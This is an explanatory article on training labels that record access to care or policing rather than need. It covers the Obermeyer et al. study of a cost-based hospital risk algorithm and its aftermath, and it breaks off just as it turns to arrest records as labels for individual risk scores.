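# Training labels that record past access to resources instead of need

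## What does a training label record, and what is it meant to record?

A training label is the recorded value that a machine-learning model learns to predict. Hospitals, courts, lenders and employers use such models to rank people, and they usually take the labels from records kept for other purposes, such as bills, arrest logs and past decisions on applications. An entry in those records depends partly on the person's condition, such as an illness, and partly on whether the person got the appointment, police attention or hearing that creates an entry. If some groups have been more likely than others to get these, a model can predict the label correctly and still rank people wrongly for the decision it is used to make. The same problem affects AI systems trained on human feedback, because people also give that feedback under unequal conditions.

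### From past cases to a decision

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives many past cases, each with some inputs and a label, and adjusts a formula until it predicts the labels well from the inputs. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, illustrate this with four imaginary patients. The inputs are age, family history of diabetes, fatigue, blurred vision and how often the patient urinates in a day. The label is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. After training, the formula turns a new person's inputs into a numerical score. An institution then picks a threshold, and people whose scores reach it get a follow-up test or a loan or, in a criminal court, are jailed.

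Bekker and Davis then show the same four patients as they might appear in a medical database. Two of them, aged 63 and 34, have diabetes, but only the 63-year-old has a diagnosis on file. The 34-year-old's entry looks just like those of the two healthy patients. A diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, and they note that whether a sick person makes that visit depends on socioeconomic status and how severe the symptoms are.

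The quantity a decision should respond to can differ from the quantity in the database. A decision about giving help should respond to need, such as illness, but need often goes unrecorded. A recorded quantity used in place of the intended one is a proxy. Health-care cost is a proxy for illness when a hospital looks for patients who need extra care. Courts are concerned with future offending but have data on arrests. A lender or university looking for merit may train a model on past approvals, which are earlier officials' opinions of earlier applicants. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, observe that labels come from testing, coding and paperwork and "carry the imprint of those processes."

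*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides the building of such a model into measurement and prediction. In measurement, developers choose something in the database to represent the quantity that matters, and in prediction, they fit a formula to what they chose. They can test the prediction on cases held back from training, but not the measurement, because the quantity that matters is missing from those cases too. Developers who take a convenient column as their label still make a measurement assumption, usually without writing it down.

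### Need, access and a worked example

A small model makes the mechanism visible. Let N stand for a person's need and a_g for the access of the person's group, g. Access means how readily a person with a given need obtains the service, attention or chance that leaves a record. Then:

expected record = a_g × N

The record is called "expected" because individual cases vary around the average. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a patient's care needs, which reflect health, from care costs, which reflect both health and access to care.

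Suppose people in group A receive $2,000 of care a year for each chronic condition, and people in group B receive $1,500. A care program admits everyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more, and every prediction matches the actual cost.

| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, group A | Predicted cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 (admitted) | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 (admitted) | $7,500 |
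| 6 | $12,000 (admitted) | $9,000 (admitted) |

Patients in group A qualify with 4 conditions. Patients in group B qualify at $8,000 ÷ $1,500 = 5.33 conditions, so they need 6. Even when every prediction is exactly right, a group B patient with 5 conditions does not qualify, while a healthier group A patient with 4 does.

The usual quality checks, such as calibration, would not reveal this. Calibration is the agreement between a score and the average outcome among people with that score, and analysts can check it within each group. Patients with a score of $6,000 have an average cost of $6,000 in both groups, so the score is perfectly calibrated for cost. But at that score, patients in group A have 3 conditions and patients in group B have 4, and group B has a third more conditions at every other score too.

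Sometimes the group with more access is the one harmed. If the record is an arrest and a high score leads to detention, then a_g measures exposure to the police, and the group with the larger value suffers. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) describes "a different mapping from crime to arrest" for people in heavily policed communities. The formula is crude. Access varies within groups, records may not rise in a straight line with need, and in real data a_g would reflect everything that changes the record at a given level of need, including prices and patients' own wishes. The problem remains as long as the record per unit of need differs between groups.

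### What counts as label bias

This is label bias, a difference between groups in how the label relates to the quantity it stands for. For yes-or-no labels, *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines label bias as a difference between one group and the rest in the probability that the label matches the true value. For a quantity like cost, a criterion from *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) is easier to apply. It compares people from different groups who have the same best possible prediction of the proxy, where group membership is one of the inputs. The proxy is biased if their average true values differ. In the worked example, the comparison at $6,000 gives 3 conditions in one group and 4 in the other.

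Both definitions depend on what the label is used for. The cost column has no label bias when an insurer uses it to predict how much money to set aside for next year's bills, but it is a biased label when a hospital uses it to find sick patients.

Several other faults in training data look similar but need different remedies, and the most familiar is random error. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of measuring height with a ruler, where individual readings are a little off but the average of many readings converges on the true height. On dating websites, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, so averaging over more profiles doesn't remove the error. Social scientists distinguish reliability (whether repeated measurement gives similar results) from validity (whether the measurement captures the right thing). Hospital bills can be reliable, even correct to the cent,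 and still be a poor measure of illness. In the worked example, averaging bills over several years would cancel random errors, but it would not recover the $500 missing from group B's bills for every condition.

A label can also be biased when it measures the right quantity, because the instrument may be less accurate for some groups. Li and colleagues cite the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates oxygen in the blood. It missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients at roughly three times the rate in white patients.

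A sample is unrepresentative when the training data include too few people from some group. Recruiting more of them can fix that, but it doesn't correct a biased label. In the worked example, additional patients from group B would only confirm the figure of $1,500. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the two faults using five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or switched a share of that group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones, and tested the models on unaltered data. Underrepresentation did less harm than the research literature had suggested, and label bias did more, particularly when other inputs revealed a person's group. One weakness of the comparison is that its "unbiased" test labels were the original ones, which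 in one dataset were records of reoffending, which carry a bias of their own.

Selective labels are outcomes observed for only some people, depending on an earlier decision about them. For example, data on re-arrest before trial exist only for defendants a judge released. In the spending example, by contrast, every patient has a label. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish selective labels from measurement error, but one dataset can easily have both problems. Re-arrest data are missing for detained defendants and are an imperfect measure of offending for released defendants.

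### More data and better models

With unlimited data, a standard training procedure converges on the average label for each combination of inputs. If the inputs are rich enough, that average is a_g × N. More cases and more powerful methods bring the predictions closer to that product, which contains the inequality. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, like the one in the care program above, and ask which concerns remain.

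Li and colleagues tested how a model's accuracy for men and women changes as training data accumulate. They used US census data from 1994, in which about a third of the men and a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000. They changed enough women's labels from low to high income to equalize the two rates, and treated the resulting labels as the true target. They then trained a model on the original labels, starting with 10 cases and adding more through a method that seeks out cases likely to narrow the accuracy gap between men and women. Measured against the original labels, the model was more accurate for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as data were added. Measured against the constructed target, the model was less accurate for women from the start, and the gap widened because the method had been working to improve accuracy for men.

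A second trial, on 1,471 Twitter posts that crowd workers had marked as offensive or not, found a similar result for posts in African American English. The two trials show that the effect can happen but give little idea of how often it does, because the researchers made up the true target in the first and picked the most biased available worker for each post in the second.

Adding inputs to a model can also make its predictions of the true quantity worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows when this happens. If the label equals the true quantity plus independent random noise, the common advice to add inputs holds, and more inputs improve predictions of both. If the error is systematic, an input can improve predictions of the label and worsen predictions of the true quantity. In a model linear in that input, this is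 certain to happen when the input's correlations with the label and with the true quantity, holding the other inputs fixed, have opposite signs.

Past spending comes close to this case. Two patients might each have 4 conditions, one with $8,000 in bills last year and the other with $6,000. The bills improve the forecast of next year's cost but add no information about who is sicker, so a model that uses them scores the two patients differently when they should tie. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic copy of US patient records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health. At every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who later had three or more chronic diseases.

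### Leaving group membership out

Withholding race, sex or any other group marker from the model changes nothing in the worked example if the model still receives last year's bills. If nobody's health changes, a patient in group A with 3 conditions and a patient in group B with 4 both have bills of $6,000 each year, and the model correctly forecasts $6,000 for both. Access shaped the input just as it shaped the label, so the group marker would not improve the forecasts.

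Omission would work if the only input were an accurate count of conditions. The model would then have to predict the same blended cost per condition for everybody, $1,750 if the groups are equal in size and equally ill, and its ranking would follow need. That is roughly why the smaller model did better on the patient records. But omission requires inputs that track need and reveal little about access, and rich data rarely meet that requirement.

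Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much information about gender remains when gender is left out of a model's inputs. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which reviewers had scored from 4 to 20, and biased the scores by raising the men's and lowering the women's. They left out gender and had a language model convert the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into strings of numbers. A simple regression on those numbers could still tell a randomly chosen man from a randomly chosen woman 99.6% of the time.

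They also proved a formula for how much bias a perfect predictor of the biased scores inherits. The inherited bias equals the gap that the bias creates between the groups' labels, multiplied by the degree to which the inputs reveal group membership, plus any bias the model would have had with correct labels. In their data the multiplier was about 91%. When the average adjustment reached 2.5 points in each direction, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants. The researchers chose the size of the artificial bias, but the multiplier came from real application files.

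Giving the model the group marker makes the problem worse. Mhasawade and colleagues added race to a model that predicted cost from the synthetic patient records. At the score where the program began to consider patients, Black and white patients then had equal average costs, which an auditor might take as a sign of fairness, but the gap in their chronic conditions had grown. In terms of the formula, the marker let the model learn each group's a_g more exactly.

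### Why the record cannot settle the matter

The records do not contain enough information for an analyst to estimate a_g and divide it out, because doubling a_g and halving N, or making any other offsetting change, leaves their product the same. Bills totaling $6,000 from group B are consistent with 4 conditions at $1,500 each, 3 at $2,000, or 6 at $1,000. If there were 3 conditions at $2,000, group B would have the same access as group A and would simply be healthier, and the bills cannot rule this out.

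The same problem arises with yes-or-no records. Bekker and Davis express the share of people with a recorded diagnosis as the share who have the disease multiplied by the fraction of sick people who get diagnosed. If 6% of a district's residents have diabetes on file, it could be that 6% have the disease and doctors find every case, or that 12% have it and doctors find half. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) calls the fraction diagnosed "not identifiable" for this reason. Methods that estimate it anyway need an assumption, typically that as many as possible of the people without a recorded diagnosis are undetected cases.

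*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) addresses the same problem in residents' reports of fallen trees and other hazards to city agencies. A neighborhood that sends in few reports may have few hazards or few people who report them. The paper proves that no analysis can separate these two explanations if it discards repeat reports of the same hazard. Keeping the repeats makes it possible, because the first report establishes that a hazard exists and the later ones show how readily people there report.

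Testing a model against more of the same records therefore cannot expose the fault. Coston (2026) warns in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that such tests can approve a model that predicts the proxy accurately but is invalid for its purpose. Mhasawade and colleagues' approach needs at least one other proxy that is free of the bias, and they leave open whether anyone can detect a biased label without one. For illness, a hospital's laboratory results and lists of active conditions may provide that proxy, although neither exists until a patient reaches a clinic.

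## Why did an algorithm meant to find the sickest patients overlook many Black patients?

The algorithm ranked patients by how much it predicted their care would cost, and the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, traced the problem in a commercial product that hospitals across the country were using to choose patients for extra help. Companies usually keep such products secret, but the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, along with the patients' later medical records. Although they did not name the product, news reports, including PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the UnitedHealth Group subsidiary Optum.

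### The program and the score

Hospitals run care-management programs for patients with complex needs, such as someone with diabetes, heart failure and failing kidneys. Enrolled patients get dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, which the hospital hopes will prevent crises and emergency visits. These programs are expensive, so hospitals limit the number of places. Ideally they would choose the patients the program would help most, but that requires estimating its effect on each person. Hospitals generally assume instead that the sickest patients will benefit most, and they use software to predict who those patients will be. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

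The large academic hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrollment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received information from the patients' records and considered whether the program would help.

Obermeyer and colleagues used data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. All were primary care patients under contracts that gave the hospital a financial stake in the cost of their care. About 71% had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so lack of insurance cannot explain what the researchers found.

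The algorithm scored patients for a given year using the previous year's insurance claims. These included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but the developers had left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the year being scored.

Cost was a convenient label. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that it summarizes a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. It was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost, so a developer that had chosen a different label would probably have ranked lower.

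### Equal scores, unequal illness

According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), the researchers were studying the effects of care-management programs when routine checks showed that Black patients had lower scores than equally sick White patients.

Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20, but their average risk score was only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of patients above the 97th percentile. An accurate ranking by illness would have put them much further ahead. Comparing scores without accounting for health would have missed this problem, because it would make the algorithm appear to slightly favor Black patients.

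The researchers therefore compared patients who had the same score. In their notation, R is the score, Y is an outcome, and B and W stand for Black and White patients. The score is free of bias with respect to Y if

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

or, in words, if Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. This is the within-group calibration check, and the result depends entirely on which outcome takes the place of Y.

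Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs, so an audit that looked only at cost would have found little wrong with the algorithm. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of about 4%.

The algorithm failed when judged by illness, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients.

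A count of conditions relies on diagnoses, which depend on access to a doctor, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers extrapolated from earlier clinical trials and long-term studies that the difference in blood pressure implies a 7.6% higher death rate, and the difference in HbA1c a 30% higher one. The study did not count deaths among its own patients.

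The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large distortion of the comparison by the care program itself. If the program had quickly improved the health of the people enrolled, their later test results would have been a poor guide to how sick they were when the algorithm scored them.

### Why equally sick patients had different bills

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients. Because those conditions may differ, the researchers also held the specific illnesses constant, which reduced the gap to $1,144. Differences in patients' illnesses thus account for only roughly a third of the original gap.

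Black patients had higher total costs than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they had 58% more chronic conditions and only 12% more spending. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. They averaged more emergency visits a year (0.35 against 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94).

Obermeyer and colleagues propose two main explanations, both drawn from earlier research. One is poverty, which is more common among Black patients. Even people with insurance may live far from a clinic, lack transportation, be unable to leave a job or children, or not know when to see a doctor about a symptom.

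Race also affects the care itself. Doctors may discriminate, and psychologists have documented that physicians perceive Black patients differently, for example in how much pain they can tolerate. Black patients also trust the health system less. Some studies connect this to the Tuskegee experiment, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The study of the algorithm gives most weight to a trial in Oakland, California, that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

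The study does not measure how much each cause contributes. This hardly matters for the choice of label, because every cause lowers a patient's bills without improving the patient's health.

The poverty explanation also implies that a cost label would favor wealthy patients in general. Christine Vogeli, one of the study's authors, told The Washington Post (2019) about her team's first test of the algorithm at Partners HealthCare, a Massachusetts health system. The team mapped the patients with the highest scores and found them concentrated in some of Boston's most affluent suburbs. It then decided to make only limited use of the score, alongside other information.

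### How many patients would change places

To estimate how much the bias affected selection, the researchers simulated a program without it. They replaced a White patient above a cut-off with a Black patient below it who had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the next White patient due to leave was as sick as the next Black patient due to enter.

At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Sicker Black patients would take the places of 288 White patients in a group of 1,000. The Black share rose at every cut-off above the 50th percentile.

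A hospital could not expect to reach the 46.5% figure, which is often quoted as the Black share of patients an unbiased algorithm would select. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance. It also swapped patients only across racial lines. Ranking everyone by illness would also have admitted some White patients below the cut-off who were sicker than people above it, so the Black share would probably have been lower than 46.5%.

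### The same data with three different labels

Obermeyer and colleagues also ran a separate experiment that gives a better idea of what a new label can do. They trained three algorithms of their own on a random two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third. All three used the same training process, without race as an input, and differed only in the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted "avoidable" cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

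The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest. The middle columns give those patients' share of the whole test group's costs or conditions.

| Label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

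Each algorithm did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. The Black share of the top group varied far more than accuracy did, nearly doubling from the first row to the last. A developer who compared the three on accuracy alone could have defended any of them, and would not have seen how much the choice affected who got help.

These percentages differ from those in the simulation. The starting points, 17.7% and 14.1%, come from different algorithms. Optum had trained its product on national data, while the researchers trained their cost predictor on one hospital's patients. The end points, 46.5% and 26.7%, differ because the simulation used hindsight and swapped patients only across race, whereas the third algorithm predicted illness from the previous year's data and ranked everyone together. Those data also contain less information about people who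 got less care, which may have lowered the algorithm's scores for Black patients. Comparing 14.1% with 26.7% is the fair way to measure the effect of the label alone.

### What doctors corrected

The score did not decide enrollment by itself. Only 1.3% of the observations in the sample (each covering one patient for one year) ended in enrollment, although 3% were above the upper cut-off for automatic identification, so scoring above it did not guarantee a place. Doctors might have noticed that some of their Black patients were sicker than their scores indicated.

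To find out, the researchers compared actual enrollment with four simulated rules that filled the same number of places.

| Rule for filling the places | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
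| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. That may overstate the correction, since chance could easily produce the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%. The people who enrolled were also no sicker than a random draw of patients with similar scores. Choosing the sickest patients at each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9% without changing the score.

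These figures reflect more than doctors' judgment, because enrollment also depended on factors the simulations left out, such as which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous.

The study also does not show whom doctors would have chosen without a score. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that people should always compare an algorithm's decisions with human ones before concluding that it has made matters worse. In analyses that were unpublished at the time, his team had found that in public health, criminal justice and education, algorithms were biased, but less so than people.

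### The repair

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then tried replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, while keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758.

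This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, since little else had changed. It is weaker evidence that the new label would fix the problem. The company ran the new version on existing data, and no patient gained a place in a program as a result. The measure of improvement was a count of chronic conditions, which resembles the health part of the new label, so some improvement was likely from the start. The national dataset also left out people with public insurance.

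Obermeyer told Nature that the software part of such a repair is easy, because a developer only has to rerun the algorithm with another variable. He thought the hard part was choosing the variable. The researchers could not settle that choice for everyone with their confidential patient records, but they released a synthetic copy, which Zanger-Tishler and colleagues and Mhasawade and colleagues later used in their own tests of cost labels.

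### The New York inquiry and the company's defense

On October 25, 2019, the day after the study appeared, New York's financial services superintendent, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. They objected mainly to the label. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their warning that a Black patient's earlier costs may not capture the patient's actual medical needs.

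The regulators considered the results unlawful in New York, whether or not anyone had intended them. The letter stated that New York law forbids insurers to produce, promote or rely on a discriminatory algorithm. It was the first step in an investigation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*.

UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The study's calibration figures support this. But hospitals were using the prediction to decide who needed help, and Optum recommends the product for that purpose. On its website, in *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, the company says the product helps customers identify the people who will benefit most from health management programs.

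The company also called the researchers' conclusion misleading, because the cost model was only one of many pieces of information that a hospital should use. It told Fierce Healthcare, in *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. It pointed out that Impact Pro also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. The study tested only the cost score and observed enrollment at only one hospital. Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC Health Insights, also asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital had used it.

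At the hospital in the study, doctors had both the score and information from patients' records, but their judgment made almost no difference to the Black share. Other hospitals may well have used the score more carefully, as Vogeli's team did, but the company found the same fault in the score itself when it repeated the analysis on national data.

A better defense of the cost label is that care-management programs exist partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this made the choice reasonable, since the patients who will cost the most may also offer the largest savings. But they point out that these programs save money by preventing some crises, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for patients with costs it can prevent. In the three-label experiment, the algorithm trained on avoidable cost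 found more of those costs than the one trained on total cost (21.5% against 18.7%), and its top group was 21.0% Black instead of 14.1%. So even for saving money, total cost was probably not the best label. However, a care program cannot prevent every emergency visit or hospital stay, so the "avoidable" label includes some costs that could not have been avoided.

The New York inquiry has no known published outcome, but the financial services department later addressed related subjects. In November 2022 it sent health insurers a mandatory questionnaire about differences in health outcomes between demographic groups (HSF Kramer, *NY DFS Issues Industry Letter on Health Outcomes and Disparities*, 2022). In July 2024 it adopted guidance on insurers' use of AI (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, 2024). That guidance covers whom to insure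 (underwriting) and what to charge (pricing), not the selection of patients for extra care.

### Whether the product changed

In their 2019 paper, the researchers wrote that they hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the algorithm. That December, one of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, wrote in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (The New York Times, 2019) that both the researchers and the manufacturer had built prototypes of a fix. The researchers had also offered health systems free help with building replacements and had found "many takers," according to the Deccan Herald's version of the article. Some hospitals may therefore have changed their own scores, whether or not Optum changed its product.

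In February 2024, more than four years later, Obermeyer told the US Senate Finance Committee that he had worked without pay with the company's technical staff to rebuild the algorithm around a different outcome, which made it much less biased. But he said it was "not totally clear" whether the company was then selling the new version or the original (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). No public evidence has since shown which version it sells.

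Obermeyer was more pessimistic about the wider industry. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), he stated that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today." Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker had written to major insurers after the study. Obermeyer believed the letters had a great impact, but he told the committee that none of the companies had publicly disavowed using cost predictors for health decisions. He estimated that such algorithms affected about 150 million patients a year in 2019. Wyden suggested that the current number might be 100 million. Obermeyer did not endorse that figure, and answered only that he believed the algorithms were still in use and had seen no evidence of their withdrawal. He is well placed to know, but he was giving his expert judgment, not the results of a survey of hospitals.

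Optum continued to market Impact Pro. A version of its product page carries a notice about the February 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, another UnitedHealth company, so the page was still online after the attack. It offers forecasts of both "expenditure costs and medical service needs". This wording lists cost separately from need, but the page doesn't specify which label the score that a hospital would use to choose patients is based on.

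Models that predict hospital readmission may have the same problem as those that predict cost. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) reviewed four models that predict whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days of discharge. Hospitals use these predictions to direct follow-up care. The four included LACE and HOSPITAL, which are among the most studied, and a model from Johns Hopkins ACG, a widely used commercial system. Wang and colleagues warn that readmission measures how much care people use, not how much they need, so the models could underestimate risk for people with poor access. They found no validation study that compared the models' performance for Black and White patients. Their review was a structured reading of the published evidence, so it identifies a likely source of bias but doesn't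 measure it.

There is no direct evidence that cost labels remained common in care management in 2025 and 2026, or that the industry had abandoned them. The commercial reason for using them remains. IBM's *Revolutionizing total cost of care* (2025) promotes predictive software to insurers as a way to find members who are at risk or may become so, and anticipates savings of up to 3% of medical spending. It does not specify what the software learns to predict. In his testimony, Obermeyer asked Congress to require developers to disclose this, and to stop them from describing a prediction of cost as a prediction of "health risks" or "health needs."

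## Do arrest records measure crime or policing?

Arrest records measure both, and the mix depends on the offense. Police discover most drug possession cases themselves, so the number of drug arrests depends heavily on where officers patrol. They more often learn of robberies and assaults from a victim or witness, and the racial makeup of people arrested for these crimes roughly matches victims' descriptions of the offenders. Models trained on arrest records mainly help courts estimate a person's risk of re-arrest and help police departments forecast where crime will happen. The forecasts create an extra problem because they influence where officers patrol, which affects the arrests recorded next.

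### From an offense to a label

Crimes become known to the police in two ways, as Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. Someone reports the crime, or officers discover it, as they often do with drug possession and drunk driving. Officers may then make an arrest, issue a fine or citation, or let the person go with a warning that leaves no record. Some reports also go nowhere, because the police never record or investigate them. A typical label for a risk score is 1 if police arrest the person again within two years of release and 0 if they don't. For any one offense,

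chance of arrest = chance that police learn of it × chance of arrest once they know

This product does the job that a_g did in the formula for medical spending.

Past deployment of police affects both whether they learn of a crime and whether they make an arrest. Officers discover more crimes where they patrol more. But people who have lived with frequent street stops or police misconduct tend to trust officers less, and may be less willing to call them or identify a suspect. Heavy policing could therefore raise a neighborhood's drug arrests while lowering its arrests for violence. A department that assigns few investigators to a neighborhood will also make fewer arrests from the same number of reports. Most risk scores include these effects twice, because they use a person's earlier arrests as an input and later arrests as the label.

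### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers consider arrests for violent crime the least biased label available. Police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a serious assault than for a minor offense. Victims of violence also usually see the offender, so analysts can compare the race of people arrested with the race victims give in surveys, as the Bureau of Justice Statistics did in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021). *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that in earlier comparisons the two roughly matched for the four types of violent crime that both sources cover. This is good evidence against a large racial bias in arrests for violent crime on average, but a rough national match could still hide large differences between places or types of crime.

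Fogliato and colleagues looked for such differences in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
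| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

In these records, police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders for every type of crime, the opposite of the usual worry about arrest data. Much of the gap came from where the incidents happened. For simple assault, the gap was 14 percentage points overall but averaged only 6 within states. In Tennessee it was 20 points. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each area, Black and White offenders had similar chances of arrest. But Memphis accounted for half of the state's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White one, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders.

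The researchers then used regression to control for factors such as injuries, weapons and whether the victim knew the offender. They found no consistent effect of race. When the victim was White, White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested. When the victim was Black, the difference shrank or, for rape and simple assault, reversed.

Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Fogliato and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because the FBI data contain almost nothing about cooperation. The one available indicator, the share of cases closed because the victim would not cooperate, did not differ by race. Departments may also record incidents differently.

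FBI data also leave out crimes that nobody reported. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same researchers, accounts for these crimes using a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police found out. It uses 11,145 incidents from the survey to estimate how the chance of police finding out depends on the type of crime, the people involved and the circumstances, then applies those estimates to the police records. For example, if similar robberies have a 50% chance of reaching the police, each recorded robbery counts as two, so 100 records with 40 arrests would mean 200 robberies and an arrest rate of 20% instead of 40%.

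Those invented numbers are close to the real result for violent crime overall. About half of violent offenses became known to the police, and about one in five ended in an arrest. Crimes by Black offenders were slightly more likely to become known to the police and less likely to lead to an arrest. The racial differences were mostly small after adjustment for unreported crime and the circumstances of each incident. The method assumes that an incident with given characteristics is as likely to reach the police in the FBI data as in the survey. Nobody can check this directly because the two sets of records cannot be linked case by case.

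The pattern is different for drug offenses and drunk driving, where the best evidence comes from people's own admissions. Zilka and colleagues used a national survey that asks people about their drug use, drug selling, driving under the influence and arrests. Among men who admitted to these offenses, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than White men to report an arrest. So a label that counts every kind of arrest mixes offenses for which Black offenders are more likely than White offenders to be arrested with others for which they are equally or less likely to be arrested.

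### Scores for individuals

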